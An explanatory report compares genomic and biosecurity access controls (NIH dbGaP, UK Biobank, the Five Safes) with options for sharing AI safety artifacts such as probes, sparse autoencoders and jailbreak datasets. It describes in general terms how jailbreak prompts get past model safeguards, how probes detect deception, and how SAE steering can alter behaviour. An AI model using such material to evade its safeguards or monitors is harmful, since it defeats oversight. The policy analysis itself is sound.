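# Lessons from genomic and biosecurity access controls for sharing AI safety artifacts

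## What are AI safety artifacts, and what is controlled access?

AI safety artifacts are reusable files produced by AI safety research, such as safety probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and jailbreak datasets. Their developers have to decide how to release them, because other researchers could use the files to check published results or build better defences, but an attacker might use them to learn what a defence misses. Open publication helps both groups and is hard to undo. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that once a developer has released every part of a model, some version of it will probably stay available permanently. The same applies to a probe or a jailbreak dataset.

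Under controlled access, a gatekeeper releases material only to approved applicants, on stated terms. This is a middle option between publishing a file and keeping it private. Genomic repositories such as dbGaP, the US government's archive of genetic studies, have worked this way for years, as have programmes that handle dangerous pathogens.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and jailbreak datasets

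A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A safety probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as input and produces a score for something a defender wants to catch, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds them. The team labels a set of prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, saves the activations from a layer near the middle, and fits the probe to predict the labels. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the score for a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words) is

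score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is a list of learned weights. The system adds a constant, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and compares it with a threshold. The file therefore holds little more than w, the constant and the threshold, typically a few thousand numbers.

Defenders like probes because they take little compute. The model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate, though with wide error bars, by relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a full language model. Google now runs probes of this kind in Gemini.

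However, a probe works only with the model and layer that supplied its training data, and often only for one sort of behaviour. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments. Accuracy exceeded 90% on the best reasoning models but was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Deception probes usually learn from a pair of contrasting instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and they advise organisations to match probes to particular threats. Another team reusing a probe would therefore probably need its training prompts too, which makes the release larger and possibly more sensitive.

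An SAE has a broader purpose. It rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active "features", many of which people can interpret. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. The SAE takes an activation vector h with D numbers and computes a code z with K numbers, where K is much larger than D, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)  and  ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

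Training moves ĥ closer to h while keeping most of z at or near zero. It does not change the language model. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by finding the texts that activate it most strongly, or by adding the feature to the model's activations and observing what changes.

The file consists mainly of the two weight matrices. If D is about 4,000 and K about 64,000, they hold roughly 512 million numbers for a single layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an open suite of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, includes a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails, which responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince". Switching on another set of features makes the model talk like a pirate. Researchers use the suite to study jailbreaks, refusals and gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar suite for Alibaba's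 Qwen models, is also used to develop models. Misuse is a worry because adjusting features can change a model's behaviour in ways that don't make it safer. SAEs are also much harder to rebuild than probes. Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

A jailbreak dataset, the simplest of these files, is a collection of prompts that have made, or are meant to make, a model ignore its safeguards. A typical row might contain the prompt, the type of harm it is meant to elicit and whether the model complied. People write some of the prompts, and automated systems generate others. Defenders mainly use the datasets for testing. Kramár and colleagues kept existing jailbreaks out of their training data and then measured how many the finished probe missed, because a probe trained on those prompts might have learned to recognise only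 them. Jailbreaks were still a weak point. Attackers need less skill to use a jailbreak dataset than any of the other artifacts, because anyone can paste in a prompt that still works. Misusing a probe or an SAE takes some technical ability and access to a model's internals.

### What the checks can establish

Genomics has the most developed vocabulary for access. *Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018), written for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, contrasts open access, where data are free on the web, with controlled access, where researchers apply project by project and a committee often reviews their plans. It proposes a tier in between, called registered access, where researchers and clinicians prove who they are, agree to a standard set of promises and can then use many datasets without a separate review for each.

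**Intent attestation** is the applicant's signed or clicked statement of what the material is for. It doesn't verify that the statement is true. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, notes that whether a chatbot request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, but a user can easily invent that context. Even a false statement has some value, because the gatekeeper can later hold the applicant to it.

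**A credential check** verifies who applicants are, where they work and whether they are qualified or barred. Some methods establish identity with more certainty than others. Dyke and colleagues warn that self-reported details provide little accountability, and that an institutional email address often fails to distinguish researchers from students and administrative staff. They prefer to have the employer confirm the applicant's role, or a registered colleague vouch for it. Commercial identity services can cost less than $2 per user, according to Wybitul, who expects them mainly to deter misuse and leave an audit trail.

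Knowing who someone is reveals little about their motive, though. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, observe that some intelligence agency staff betray their employers despite expensive vetting. Checking a person also doesn't control who later uses their account. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes a breach in which unregistered people exported data from the British health database through colleagues' accounts. Credential checks also turn away some legitimate users. Carter and Butchello found that common measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South.

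**A data use agreement** is a contract that legally binds the recipient to limits on use, sharing, storage and retention. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) calls its version a Data Use Certification, and UK Biobank calls its version a Material Transfer Agreement. If the applicant's employer co-signs, as Dyke and colleagues explain, the employer can be legally accountable for what the researcher does. For riskier biological tools, Carter and Butchello recommend terms that forbid any further sharing, and suggest that developers might require a signature instead of a click. The strength of a ban on sharing depends on the gatekeeper's ability to detect violations, which is a serious weakness when the material is a file of a few kilobytes.

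Two technical measures reduce this reliance on promises. A secure research platform, also called a trusted research environment, is a hosted system where approved users run their code on the data without taking the raw data away. An output check, or airlock, is a review of the files that leave the platform. Without one, a user can export restricted data labelled as results. UK Biobank had no output check when its breach occurred.

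### The Five Safes

The Five Safes is the most widely used scheme for combining such controls. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to a 2003 proposal at the UK Office for National Statistics for a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records. The scheme began with four dimensions, and a fifth, "safe data", was added by 2008. The questions below follow the framework's website, *The Five Safes*.

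| Dimension | Question | Controls that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use appropriate, lawful and ethical? | Intent attestation; limits on purpose in the data use agreement |
| Safe people | Will the users handle the data properly? | Credential check; training; the personal duties in the agreement |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes? | Secure research platform; storage terms in the agreement |
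| Safe data | Does the data itself carry a risk of disclosure? | Removal of names or other detail before release |
| Safe outputs | Could the results disclose something about a person? | Output check |

Green and Ritchie describe the dimensions of the Five Safes as scales that a data holder can adjust, so a system need not be "safe" on every one. An open dataset has no controls on projects, people, settings or outputs, so all the protection must come from thorough anonymisation. A secure facility can hold almost full detail because people review applications and outputs, users must complete training, and the computers are isolated. A licensed download falls in between. Users face some checks, but *Using the Five Safes* advises data owners to assume that researchers are sometimes careless and to remove a good deal of detail.

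Culnane and colleagues reject the framework, arguing that it uses the word "safe" without any standard for measuring safety and treats risk as fixed when people's motives and circumstances change. Green and Ritchie reply that the critics attack an absolute standard that the framework never set. This answers the objection to the word "safe", but not the objection that risk changes over time. Approval is based on the applicant's situation on the day of the decision, and the applicant may still have the file after their job, project or intentions change.

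### Protecting people and withholding a capability

The Five Safes framework developed out of a concern for privacy. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie, 2025) describes it as a way for statistical offices to share data while protecting the confidentiality of those who provide it. Genomic repositories similarly use controls mainly to protect the people described in the data. These people agreed to take part on certain conditions, and a careless or malicious user might identify them.

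Biosecurity controls protect third parties from a capability. These people do not appear in the data and have not consented to its use. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) applies the Five Safes to this problem and cites early evidence that a model can gain a capability from data. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genome sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. After some members of Bloomfield and Berke's team trained it further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

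AI safety artifacts resemble the biosecurity case. A probe's weights don't describe anyone, and the people at risk are those an attacker could harm using a model whose safeguards have failed. Carter and Butchello describe a close parallel, a study by Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS of how AI-designed sequences might evade DNA suppliers' screening. The study was defensive, but the team restricted some of its data and tools because they could help someone get past that screening. A jailbreak dataset likewise records what gets past a safeguard.

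This difference changes how several of the controls must work. A genetic dataset keeps most of its scientific value when names are removed, but a jailbreak dataset has very little left without its working prompts. Checking outputs for privacy means looking for rows about individuals, while checking them for capability requires judging what a file would enable someone to do. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. A leaked capability can also hurt anyone, whereas a privacy leak mostly hurts the people in the dataset.

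The comparison with pathogens justifies restricting access to an artifact only if there is some evidence that the artifact is dangerous. Even for biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority unrestricted. Some artifacts also raise ordinary privacy problems, because prompts collected from real users can contain personal details. Kramár and colleagues worked with user traffic from which such details had been removed.

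### Four meanings of "worked"

People who say that an access control "worked" may mean quite different things, and the evidence for each is different.

- **Deterring misuse** means that someone who would have misused the material never tried. Culnane and colleagues link temptation to the chance of getting caught, so visible monitoring should help. But a person who never applies leaves no trace, and a clean record is equally consistent with there having been no one to deter.
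- **Blocking misuse** means that someone tried and failed. Gatekeepers can count refused applications and stopped downloads. They can rarely tell how many of those people meant harm, or whether they obtained the material elsewhere.
- **Detecting misuse** means that the gatekeeper found out, through access logs, unusual download patterns or a tip. Better detection raises the number of known violations, so a repository with many recorded incidents may be safer than one with none.
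- **Keeping trust** means that the people whose cooperation makes sharing possible continue to give it. After its breach, UK Biobank wrote to every participant so that they could decide whether to stay in the study, and its committee reported that few had asked to withdraw. AI safety artifacts have no participants in this sense. The trust that matters is that of the developers and researchers who decide whether to share at all, and they could lose it either because a file leaks or because the gate keeps out colleagues with good reasons to use it.

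## How does a researcher get controlled genomic data, and what does it cost?

The Human Genome Project, which completed the first human genome sequence in 2003, put all its data in public databases with no limits on use. Data from genome-wide association studies (GWAS) are harder to share openly because these studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to disease, and so hold each person's genetic data alongside information about their health. NIH adopted a sharing policy for these studies in 2007, with two tiers of access. According to *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?*, the policy took effect in January 2008 and aimed to get data to a wide range of scientists as rapidly as possible through a central repository. A broader policy replaced it in 2014, according to The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*.

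At first, geneticists assumed that pooled figures, such as how common each variant was in a study group, could not identify anyone. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. They mixed DNA from up to a few hundred people and tested whether a particular person's DNA was in the mixture. At each of roughly 500,000 points in the genome, they calculated

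D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the frequency of a variant in the person (0, 0.5 or 1), P is its frequency in a reference population and M is its frequency in the mixture. A positive D means that the person resembles the mixture more than the population. Suppose that P is 0.30, M is 0.31 and the person has one copy of the variant, so that Y is 0.5. D is then 0.20 − 0.19, or 0.01, which is almost no evidence at all. But the team combined the results from all s points:

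T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

With 500,000 points, √s is about 700, so even a tiny shift is detectable if it is consistent. The method detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. It requires the person's own genetic profile and a reference population of similar ancestry, so it can show that a known person took part but can't identify an unknown participant. Showing that someone took part may reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the study group had the same disease. NIH already had controls on individual records by then, but the finding meant that summary statistics weren't automatically a safe alternative.

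### Following one application

Under current NIH terms, an applicant for controlled data from dbGaP, NIH's main genomic repository, must be a permanent employee at about the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist. Postdoctoral fellows, students and trainees can't apply, but they can use the data under an approved supervisor. The application also needs a signing official, who can legally bind the institution, and an IT director.

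Most of what NIH learns about the applicant comes from the institution. The signing official attests that the applicant works there and is senior enough, and the institution certifies that they are in good standing. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) tells repositories to reject personal email addresses, such as Gmail, and any application in which one person fills two roles. Repositories are supposed to move to a login service with stronger proof of identity. Until they do, they can use weaker checks, such as confirming that the applicant and the signing official share the institution's email domain. Staff may also search for the applicant's publications. An impostor would therefore need two accounts at a real institution, or would have to invent a convincing fake institution.

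The applicant next writes a research use statement, which is the intent attestation. In one or two paragraphs, it describes the objectives, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the work fits the limits on the dataset. The institution certifies that the description is truthful, but NIH can do little to check this before the research starts. NIH posts the names of approved applicants and their statements on the dbGaP website, so other scientists can notice if the published work differs from the statement. Collaborators at other institutions have to apply separately, with the same title and statement.

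The signing official also attests that the institution has followed the relevant laws and policies and obtained ethics approval if the project needs it. The amount of ethics review varies. Among 80 dbGaP users who answered a survey for *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), 16% had gone through a full ethics board review and 38% through an expedited one, while 20% said their institution had waived the requirement and 15% said it had no such requirement.

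The application then goes to a Data Access Committee (DAC). The institution that submitted the dataset has already drawn up a list of permitted uses based on the participants' consent forms, which might allow research on only one disease or exclude for-profit research. The DAC compares the research use statement with that list and considers whether the project could harm people or groups through discrimination. The DAC can establish that the proposed project is allowed, but not that the applicant will use the data only for that project.

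The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 28 repositories of individual-level human genomic data that NIH maintains or supports, of which 21 restrict access (*Human Genomic Data*, 2025). They received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023, and the DACs approved about 78%. An honest request can fail if the participants' consent doesn't cover it, so the other 22% shouldn't all be counted as blocked misuse.

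### The contract and the annual review

Once the DAC approves a request, the Data Use Certification, an agreement between the investigator, the institution and NIH, takes effect. The table gives the main terms of the version in force since 25 January 2025. The last column draws on GAO, which found that NIH learns of violations from annual reports, researchers who report themselves and whistleblowers.

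| Term | What the researcher and institution promise | How NIH might learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use only | To use the data only for the approved project and apply again for any new use | The DAC compares publications and annual reports with the research use statement |
| No re-identification | Not to identify or contact participants, or produce anything, such as a facial image, that would reveal who they are | Self-report, a whistleblower or a publication |
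| No onward sharing | Not to pass the data, or data derived from them, to anyone outside the approved group | As above, or an unapproved person's name in an annual report |
| Incident reporting | To notify NIH within 24 hours of identifying a breach or violation and send a written report within three business days | The researcher or institution has to notice the incident and admit it |
| Security | To keep the data on systems that meet the required standard | Usually a review after a suspected incident |
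| Deletion | To destroy all copies when the project ends, except an encrypted minimum for record-keeping and checking results | The researcher and institution confirm deletion |

Users must attest that their institution complies with NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on systems outside the government. Those outside the US can use an equivalent international standard. COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), written for an association of research institutions, explains that NIH allows gaps in compliance if an institution has done its best and has a plan to reduce the remaining risk. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* gives researchers a security description to paste into the application form. This is sensible where the university runs the secure system,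 but the answer then reveals very little about the individual researcher. GAO found that NIH does not proactively audit basic measures such as encryption.

In 2025 NIH extended the ban on onward sharing to AI. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from giving controlled data to public generative AI tools, and from sharing generative models and parameters trained on the data. The limit on sharing models is the part of the genomic rules closest to AI safety artifacts, since it covers what was trained on the records as well as the records themselves.

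If someone breaks the terms, NIH can suspend their access to all its controlled genomic datasets. That is a serious threat to a genetics laboratory that will need more data next year, but it matters much less to someone who wanted one dataset and already has a copy.

Approval lasts for a year. The investigator then has to renew it or close out the project, and in either case must report publications, progress and any violations. At renewal, the repository checks the identities of the applicant and signing official again. An investigator who moves to a new institution has to close the project and reapply from there. Annual renewal partly answers the objection that an approval reflects the applicant's situation on a single day, but it depends on honest reporting, and downloaded files remain usable after permission to use them expires.

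NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting health and genetic data from more than a million people, relies less on promises. It requires researchers to work on a secure platform. GAO reports that the programme audits compliance at random and receives an automatic alert when someone moves a large amount of data. Researchers may not publish findings that correspond to fewer than 20 participants.

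### Location as a proxy for trust

DACs used to apply the same criteria to foreign and American applicants. In fiscal 2023, about 7% of requests came from what the US government calls "countries of concern", almost all of them from China. DACs approved these requests at a similar rate to the rest. In April 2024, NIH told its DACs to reject every new request from people and organisations in those countries.

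NIH officials told GAO that a small number of requests had raised doubts about who the applicants were or whether the requests were legitimate. They also gave three practical reasons. Reviews were labour-intensive, and NIH had received an average of more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries. NIH expected to reject many of them anyway, because it doubted the applicants could meet its terms. It also wanted to avoid approving projects it might soon have to cut off under a February 2024 executive order on Americans' bulk personal data.

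The expectation of many rejections is hard to reconcile with an approval rate of around 78%. Either the earlier reviews had missed the problems NIH had in mind, or its standard had changed. None of the violations NIH had confirmed by May 2024 involved these countries, but this is weak evidence of safety because a government that secretly obtained a copy would be unlikely to report it.

An applicant's location is more useful for judging their legal exposure than their honesty. US intelligence officials warn that China's national security laws allow the government to compel companies to hand over data. An honest applicant there may be unable to refuse such an order, and vetting would not reveal whether one was coming. But location is easy to disguise. Experts told GAO that some Chinese businesses hide their origins behind front companies and frequent name changes, so the rule works best against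 applicants who are truthful about where they are. NIH officials said that restricting foreign researchers places additional restrictions on domestic ones and can slow discoveries.

The 2024 instruction covered new requests, and NIH continued to consider renewals for a time. Since 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled repositories.

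### Attempts to standardise the checks

A researcher who needs data from several repositories may face a different form and committee at each one. *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators of implementing automated decision support* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 17 data access committee members, whose application forms ranged from 3 to 18 pages. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health has developed several standards to reduce this duplication.

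Its Data Use Ontology is a set of machine-readable codes for what participants' consent allows, such as general research, health research or research on a particular disease. If a repository codes its datasets and the applicant's purpose in the same way, software can compare them, and the Broad Institute, a US research centre, built a system called DUOS to do this. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that DUOS agreed with human decisions 100% of the time in recent tests, and that it codifies 93% of the genomic datasets in dbGaP. The 93% measures how much of the archive the codes can describe, not how many requests software decides. Agreement with a DAC is also a limited test, because the software and the committee both rely on the applicant's own account and a plausible lie would get past either.

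Committees have been cautious about automation. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 35 members of data access committees worldwide in 2022. When asked about a system that would approve or reject requests without human review, 46% were interested but unsure of the technicalities, and 23% were not interested. Only 29% wanted it for general research datasets and 14% for disease-specific ones. Most of the committee members interviewed in the other study still reviewed requests by hand. Some said their institutions had more urgent priorities, and one expected streamlining only after "something bad" happened. Some of the research team work at the Broad Institute, and members of the team lead a working group from which both studies recruited some of their respondents. The respondents were therefore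 probably more interested in standardisation than most committee members.

A researcher passport is a digital credential that carries a person's verified identity and permissions between repositories, so that each one doesn't have to repeat the same checks. The NIH guidebook includes passports in its target system, but the interim checks of email domains and signatures show that not every repository was ready for them in 2025.

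NIH has given less support to registered access, which skips the project-by-project review. The common standards that NIH (2025) introduced in stages up to February 2026 apply to repositories that review each request in advance, so they don't cover those that only require registration. The standards make applications, contracts and security rules more alike, which should save some effort without removing the review. In December 2025 NIH proposed going further, with a single policy on which types of data need controlled access, and took comments until March 2026.

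### Waiting for data

The paperwork doesn't look very demanding. NIH (2026) estimates that a request takes the investigator 45 minutes and the signing official 30. A renewal or close-out takes them 15 and 18 minutes respectively. The wait for data is much longer. In the 2014 survey of 80 dbGaP users, 37.5% received their data within three months of starting their first application, and another 37.5% waited three to four months. People who had applied more than once reported much the same times for their latest request, so experience didn't seem to shorten the wait.

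*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes the experience of a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that compares tumours from children with cancer against more than 11,000 samples, mostly from public repositories. Straightforward approvals took two to three months on average, and complicated ones took up to six. Each agreement went through several levels of internal review, including review by the university's lawyers. One Canadian request needed approval from the country's finance ministry. Obtaining a dataset and preparing it for use took five to six months on average.

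Some of that effort was wasted because the team couldn't inspect the data before getting permission. In one case it waited a few months for approval, only to find that the dataset contained the wrong type of sequencing. The data it needed were in another dataset that was mislabeled. Between June 2016 and August 2018, the team also spent about 350 hours processing 166 samples that turned out to be too poor to use. These examples come from one group that wanted an unusually large amount of data, but better public descriptions would have prevented some of the waste without weakening the controls.

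The committees account for only part of the delay. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 36% of respondents said their DAC usually finished a review in less than a week, while 27% said it took at least four weeks. The most common cause of delay was missing information in the application, named by 71%. Verifying the researcher's identity came next at 34%, and 23% mentioned checking the institution. Recent papers give similar review times. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture of isoform variation* (2025) tells readers to expect three to nine weeks for its data, and *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026) says the NIH committee typically responds within several weeks. Because these times are guidance for readers rather than measurements, and exclude the time applicants spend getting signatures, they can't show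 whether the whole process has become faster since 2014.

### Inconsistent decisions, unused data and excluded researchers

Data access committees (DACs) work in different ways. According to Lawson and colleagues, 41% of DACs require a unanimous decision, another 41% use a majority vote and 15% leave the decision to the chair. A single member handles requests at 11% of DACs. When assessing a request, 63% always or often consult the original consent form, but 12% never do. Disagreement within the committee about what the terms allow was a common cause of delay for 29%. Most members (71%) said that the work wasn't in their job description.

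The same application could plausibly succeed at one DAC and fail at another, but neither study tested this by sending identical applications to several committees. Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015) warn in *Controlled Access under Review* that scientists who help to run the DAC for a dataset they produced may have a conflict of interest, because they may prefer to keep the data from competitors.

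Controls seem to push some researchers towards more convenient data, but the evidence that they leave data unused is indirect. Researchers interviewed for *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* (2014) turned first to their own data, their collaborators' data or open databases, and applied to a controlled repository only when those failed. They described applying as slow and frustrating. Lawson and colleagues cite another study in which geneticists chose data from private companies partly because access was easier, even though a company's customers may be less diverse than the population the research is meant to help. Demand for controlled data is still growing, however. In Lawson and colleagues' own survey, half of the DAC members said that requests were increasing, and 41% said that they were steady.

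Simple comparisons of how much open and controlled data are used can mislead. One earlier analysis compared the International Cancer Genome Consortium, which controls access, with the Personal Genome Project, where volunteers publish their own data. The consortium's access office objected in *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* that the analysis counted website viewers for the open project but authorised research projects for the controlled one. People who view a website haven't necessarily used the data.

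Exclusion is the hardest burden to measure, because people who know they are ineligible don't apply. NIH's rules shut out researchers who have no institution to sign for them, and they make junior scientists depend on a senior colleague. The security standard may exclude poorer institutions too. COGR calls the cost of meeting it substantial, particularly for institutions without a secure system. In its comments on the 2025 proposals, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH to avoid prescriptive security standards that burden under-resourced institutions. Both warnings come from organisations whose members bear the costs, and neither includes a count of the researchers excluded.

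### Why accept these costs?

The main defence is that participants agreed to share their data on certain conditions, and might not have agreed without them. Someone may be happy to help cancer researchers but unwilling to help a company make money, or worried that a record of illness or illegal behaviour will become public. If NIH ignored those limits, it would break a promise to existing participants and could make it harder to recruit new ones. A delay of several months may be worth accepting for a dataset that wouldn't otherwise exist. Some committee members are wary of automation for the same reason. One told Rahimzadeh and colleagues that their committee wasn't sure how citizens would feel about a machine deciding who sees their data.

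This defence is strongest where the controls carry out participants' wishes. NIH policy allows open sharing when people have explicitly consented to it, and some do, as the volunteers in the Personal Genome Project did. But they chose an unusually public study, so they are a poor guide to what most patients would accept. The defence also justifies some parts of the process better than others. Checking a proposed use against a consent form protects the participant directly, but months spent on incomplete forms, mislabelled files and duplicate legal reviews do not. None of the studies of delay or committee practice described here measured whether fewer people would volunteer if approval were quicker.

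## What do the violation records of genomic repositories show?

NIH has recorded very few violations under controlled access. Its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 between 2007 and 1 July 2018, a period in which the agency approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data. That is 0.09% of approved requests, which NIH rounds to 0.1%.

Only some of the 38 violations were what most people would call misuse, where an approved researcher uses data improperly. Others happened because the scientists supplying a dataset made mistakes while preparing it. There were also technical faults. A configuration error sent approved users the wrong data, and software problems gave, or could have given, unapproved people access to data. The total also includes cases where researchers published before the end of a period reserved for the team that collected the data, which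 is unfair to that team but doesn't put participants at risk.

GAO obtained a second set of records from NIH, covering July 2018 to May 2024. It contains 40 confirmed violations, of which 36 involved restricted data.

| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Publication didn't cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
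| Research that broke limits on secondary use, such as a ban on for-profit research | 3 |
| Unapproved people accessed the data | 3 |
| Data still contained identifying details | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

GAO didn't consider the ten missing citations security violations and included them only for completeness. Excluding them leaves 30 violations in just under six years. The "other" row again includes cases in which NIH's own systems let in unapproved users and cases in which institutions kept data on poorly secured servers.

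The second period was little more than half as long as the first but produced slightly more violations. This could reflect more misuse, more requests or better detection, and it is hard to tell which because GAO gives no matching total of approved requests. The New York Times investigation *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) quotes an NIH figure of more than 92,000 approvals since 2007, which would leave about 50,000 since July 2018. But GAO's figures work out to about 37,000 approvals in fiscal 2023 alone, so the totals probably count different things. McIntire also found at least 63 incidents since 2007 in government records. The two official counts add up to 78, but they include missing citations and early publication, which McIntire's definition seems to leave out.

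### How violations come to light

NIH learned of the 40 violations from self-reports, whistleblowers, and the reviews that its data access committees (DACs) conduct at renewal and close-out. The reviews, which also check that publications cite the database, are best at catching violations by researchers who publish their results and fill in the forms honestly. That may be why missing citations are the largest category, since anyone who reads the paper can see the omission.

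DACs imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, such as suspending access or requiring a plan to fix the problem. NIH was still investigating nine cases in September 2024. It often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported a violation themselves and corrected it quickly. This policy is sensible in a system that relies on self-reporting, because punishing everyone who reported themselves would discourage others from doing so. It also makes the number of penalties a poor guide to how many violations were serious.

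GAO's main criticism was that NIH checked whether researchers had followed the security rules only when it had reason to suspect a problem. NIH officials said the volume of research would make comprehensive reviews difficult. GAO accepted that resources were limited but said NIH could make more use of the renewal reviews and progress reports it already had.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had an even cleaner record. It maintains four restricted repositories of human genomic data and had identified no security incidents involving genomic research by September 2024. But one of its centres relied on researchers to certify their own compliance and report their own incidents. Another CDC programme visits research sites at least every two years to review their security, which would make a record of no incidents stronger evidence of compliance.

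### From recorded violations to actual violations

The recorded rate depends on how many violations occur and on what share of them NIH finds:

actual rate = recorded rate ÷ detection rate

If NIH found one in ten violations before July 2018, the 38 recorded violations would imply 380 actual ones, or about 1% of approved requests instead of 0.1%. The 10% figure is an assumption. Neither NIH nor GAO estimates the true detection rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen.

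| Assumed detection rate | Implied violations | Share of 42,292 approved requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 0.09% |
| 50% | 76 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 380 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 3,800 | 9% |

Assuming a single detection rate is also a simplification. NIH probably finds a large share of missing citations but a much smaller share of cases where someone quietly gives a colleague a copy of the data. If so, the recorded violations overrepresent minor mistakes and underrepresent deliberate breaches.

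Random audits could narrow the range. If NIH thoroughly inspected 300 randomly chosen projects and found no violations, it could be about 95% confident that the actual rate was below 1%. This assumes that inspections catch every violation, which is optimistic when the violation is a copied file. Even so, 300 inspections would be better evidence of the actual rate than tens of thousands of approvals without follow-up.

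The rate doesn't measure harm either, because a forgotten citation counts the same as a copied dataset that someone refuses to delete. The few cases with a detailed public record are therefore more useful for understanding how the controls fail.

### Bryan Pesta and the Philadelphia data

Bryan Pesta was a tenured professor at Cleveland State University. In March 2018 he met John Fuerst, a graduate student, and they discussed a project on race and IQ. They wanted an NIH dataset on the mental health and cognitive development of around 10,000 young people from the Philadelphia area. Pesta later sued university officials for firing him, which put many of the documents on the public record. In *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), Judge Helene White describes what Pesta told NIH and the university about his plans.

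| Date in 2018 | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | NIH | To find out whether the sexes differ in general cognitive ability |
| 15 July | NIH | To find out whether genetic ancestry predicts mental health |
| 11 September | Cleveland State, in a request for a sabbatical | To find out whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability, and why some people and groups are "smarter than others" |
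| 19 September | NIH | To test how well polygenic scores, which combine the effects of many genetic variants, work across ethnic groups for educational attainment and schizophrenia |

The university received the clearest description, eight days before the last NIH request. It was also a party to the NIH agreements, so it could compare the two accounts, whereas the DAC saw only the NIH requests.

McIntire quotes emails from the lawsuit that suggest the first request was a pretext. Fuerst told Pesta that focusing on differences between men and women would be "a sneaky way" to get the data for studying race. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger who worked with them, suggested masking the nature of further studies "with usual medical terms". The DAC had little chance of noticing, because the participants' consent allowed the stated purpose.

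On 30 August 2019, Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker published a paper proposing that genetics may partly explain differences in average intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. According to McIntire, mainstream geneticists have rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific. Pesta had renewed his access to the data on 29 August without mentioning the paper, although the journal had accepted it the day before.

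Researchers at other institutions noticed the paper and complained to Cleveland State in September. On 19 September, NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data, but it did not reach its findings until May 2021. It concluded that he had done research that his second request did not cover, uploaded data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands and failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed. The server ran a program that predicts hair, eye and skin colour from DNA. When NIH rejected his appeal that August, it added that Fuerst apparently had the data and had refused to destroy them.

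NIH banned Pesta from its controlled genomic data for three years. The university's provost called this the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher. The university then held its own investigation, which also faulted him for lacking ethics approval and failing to disclose outside funding. The university fired him in February 2022.

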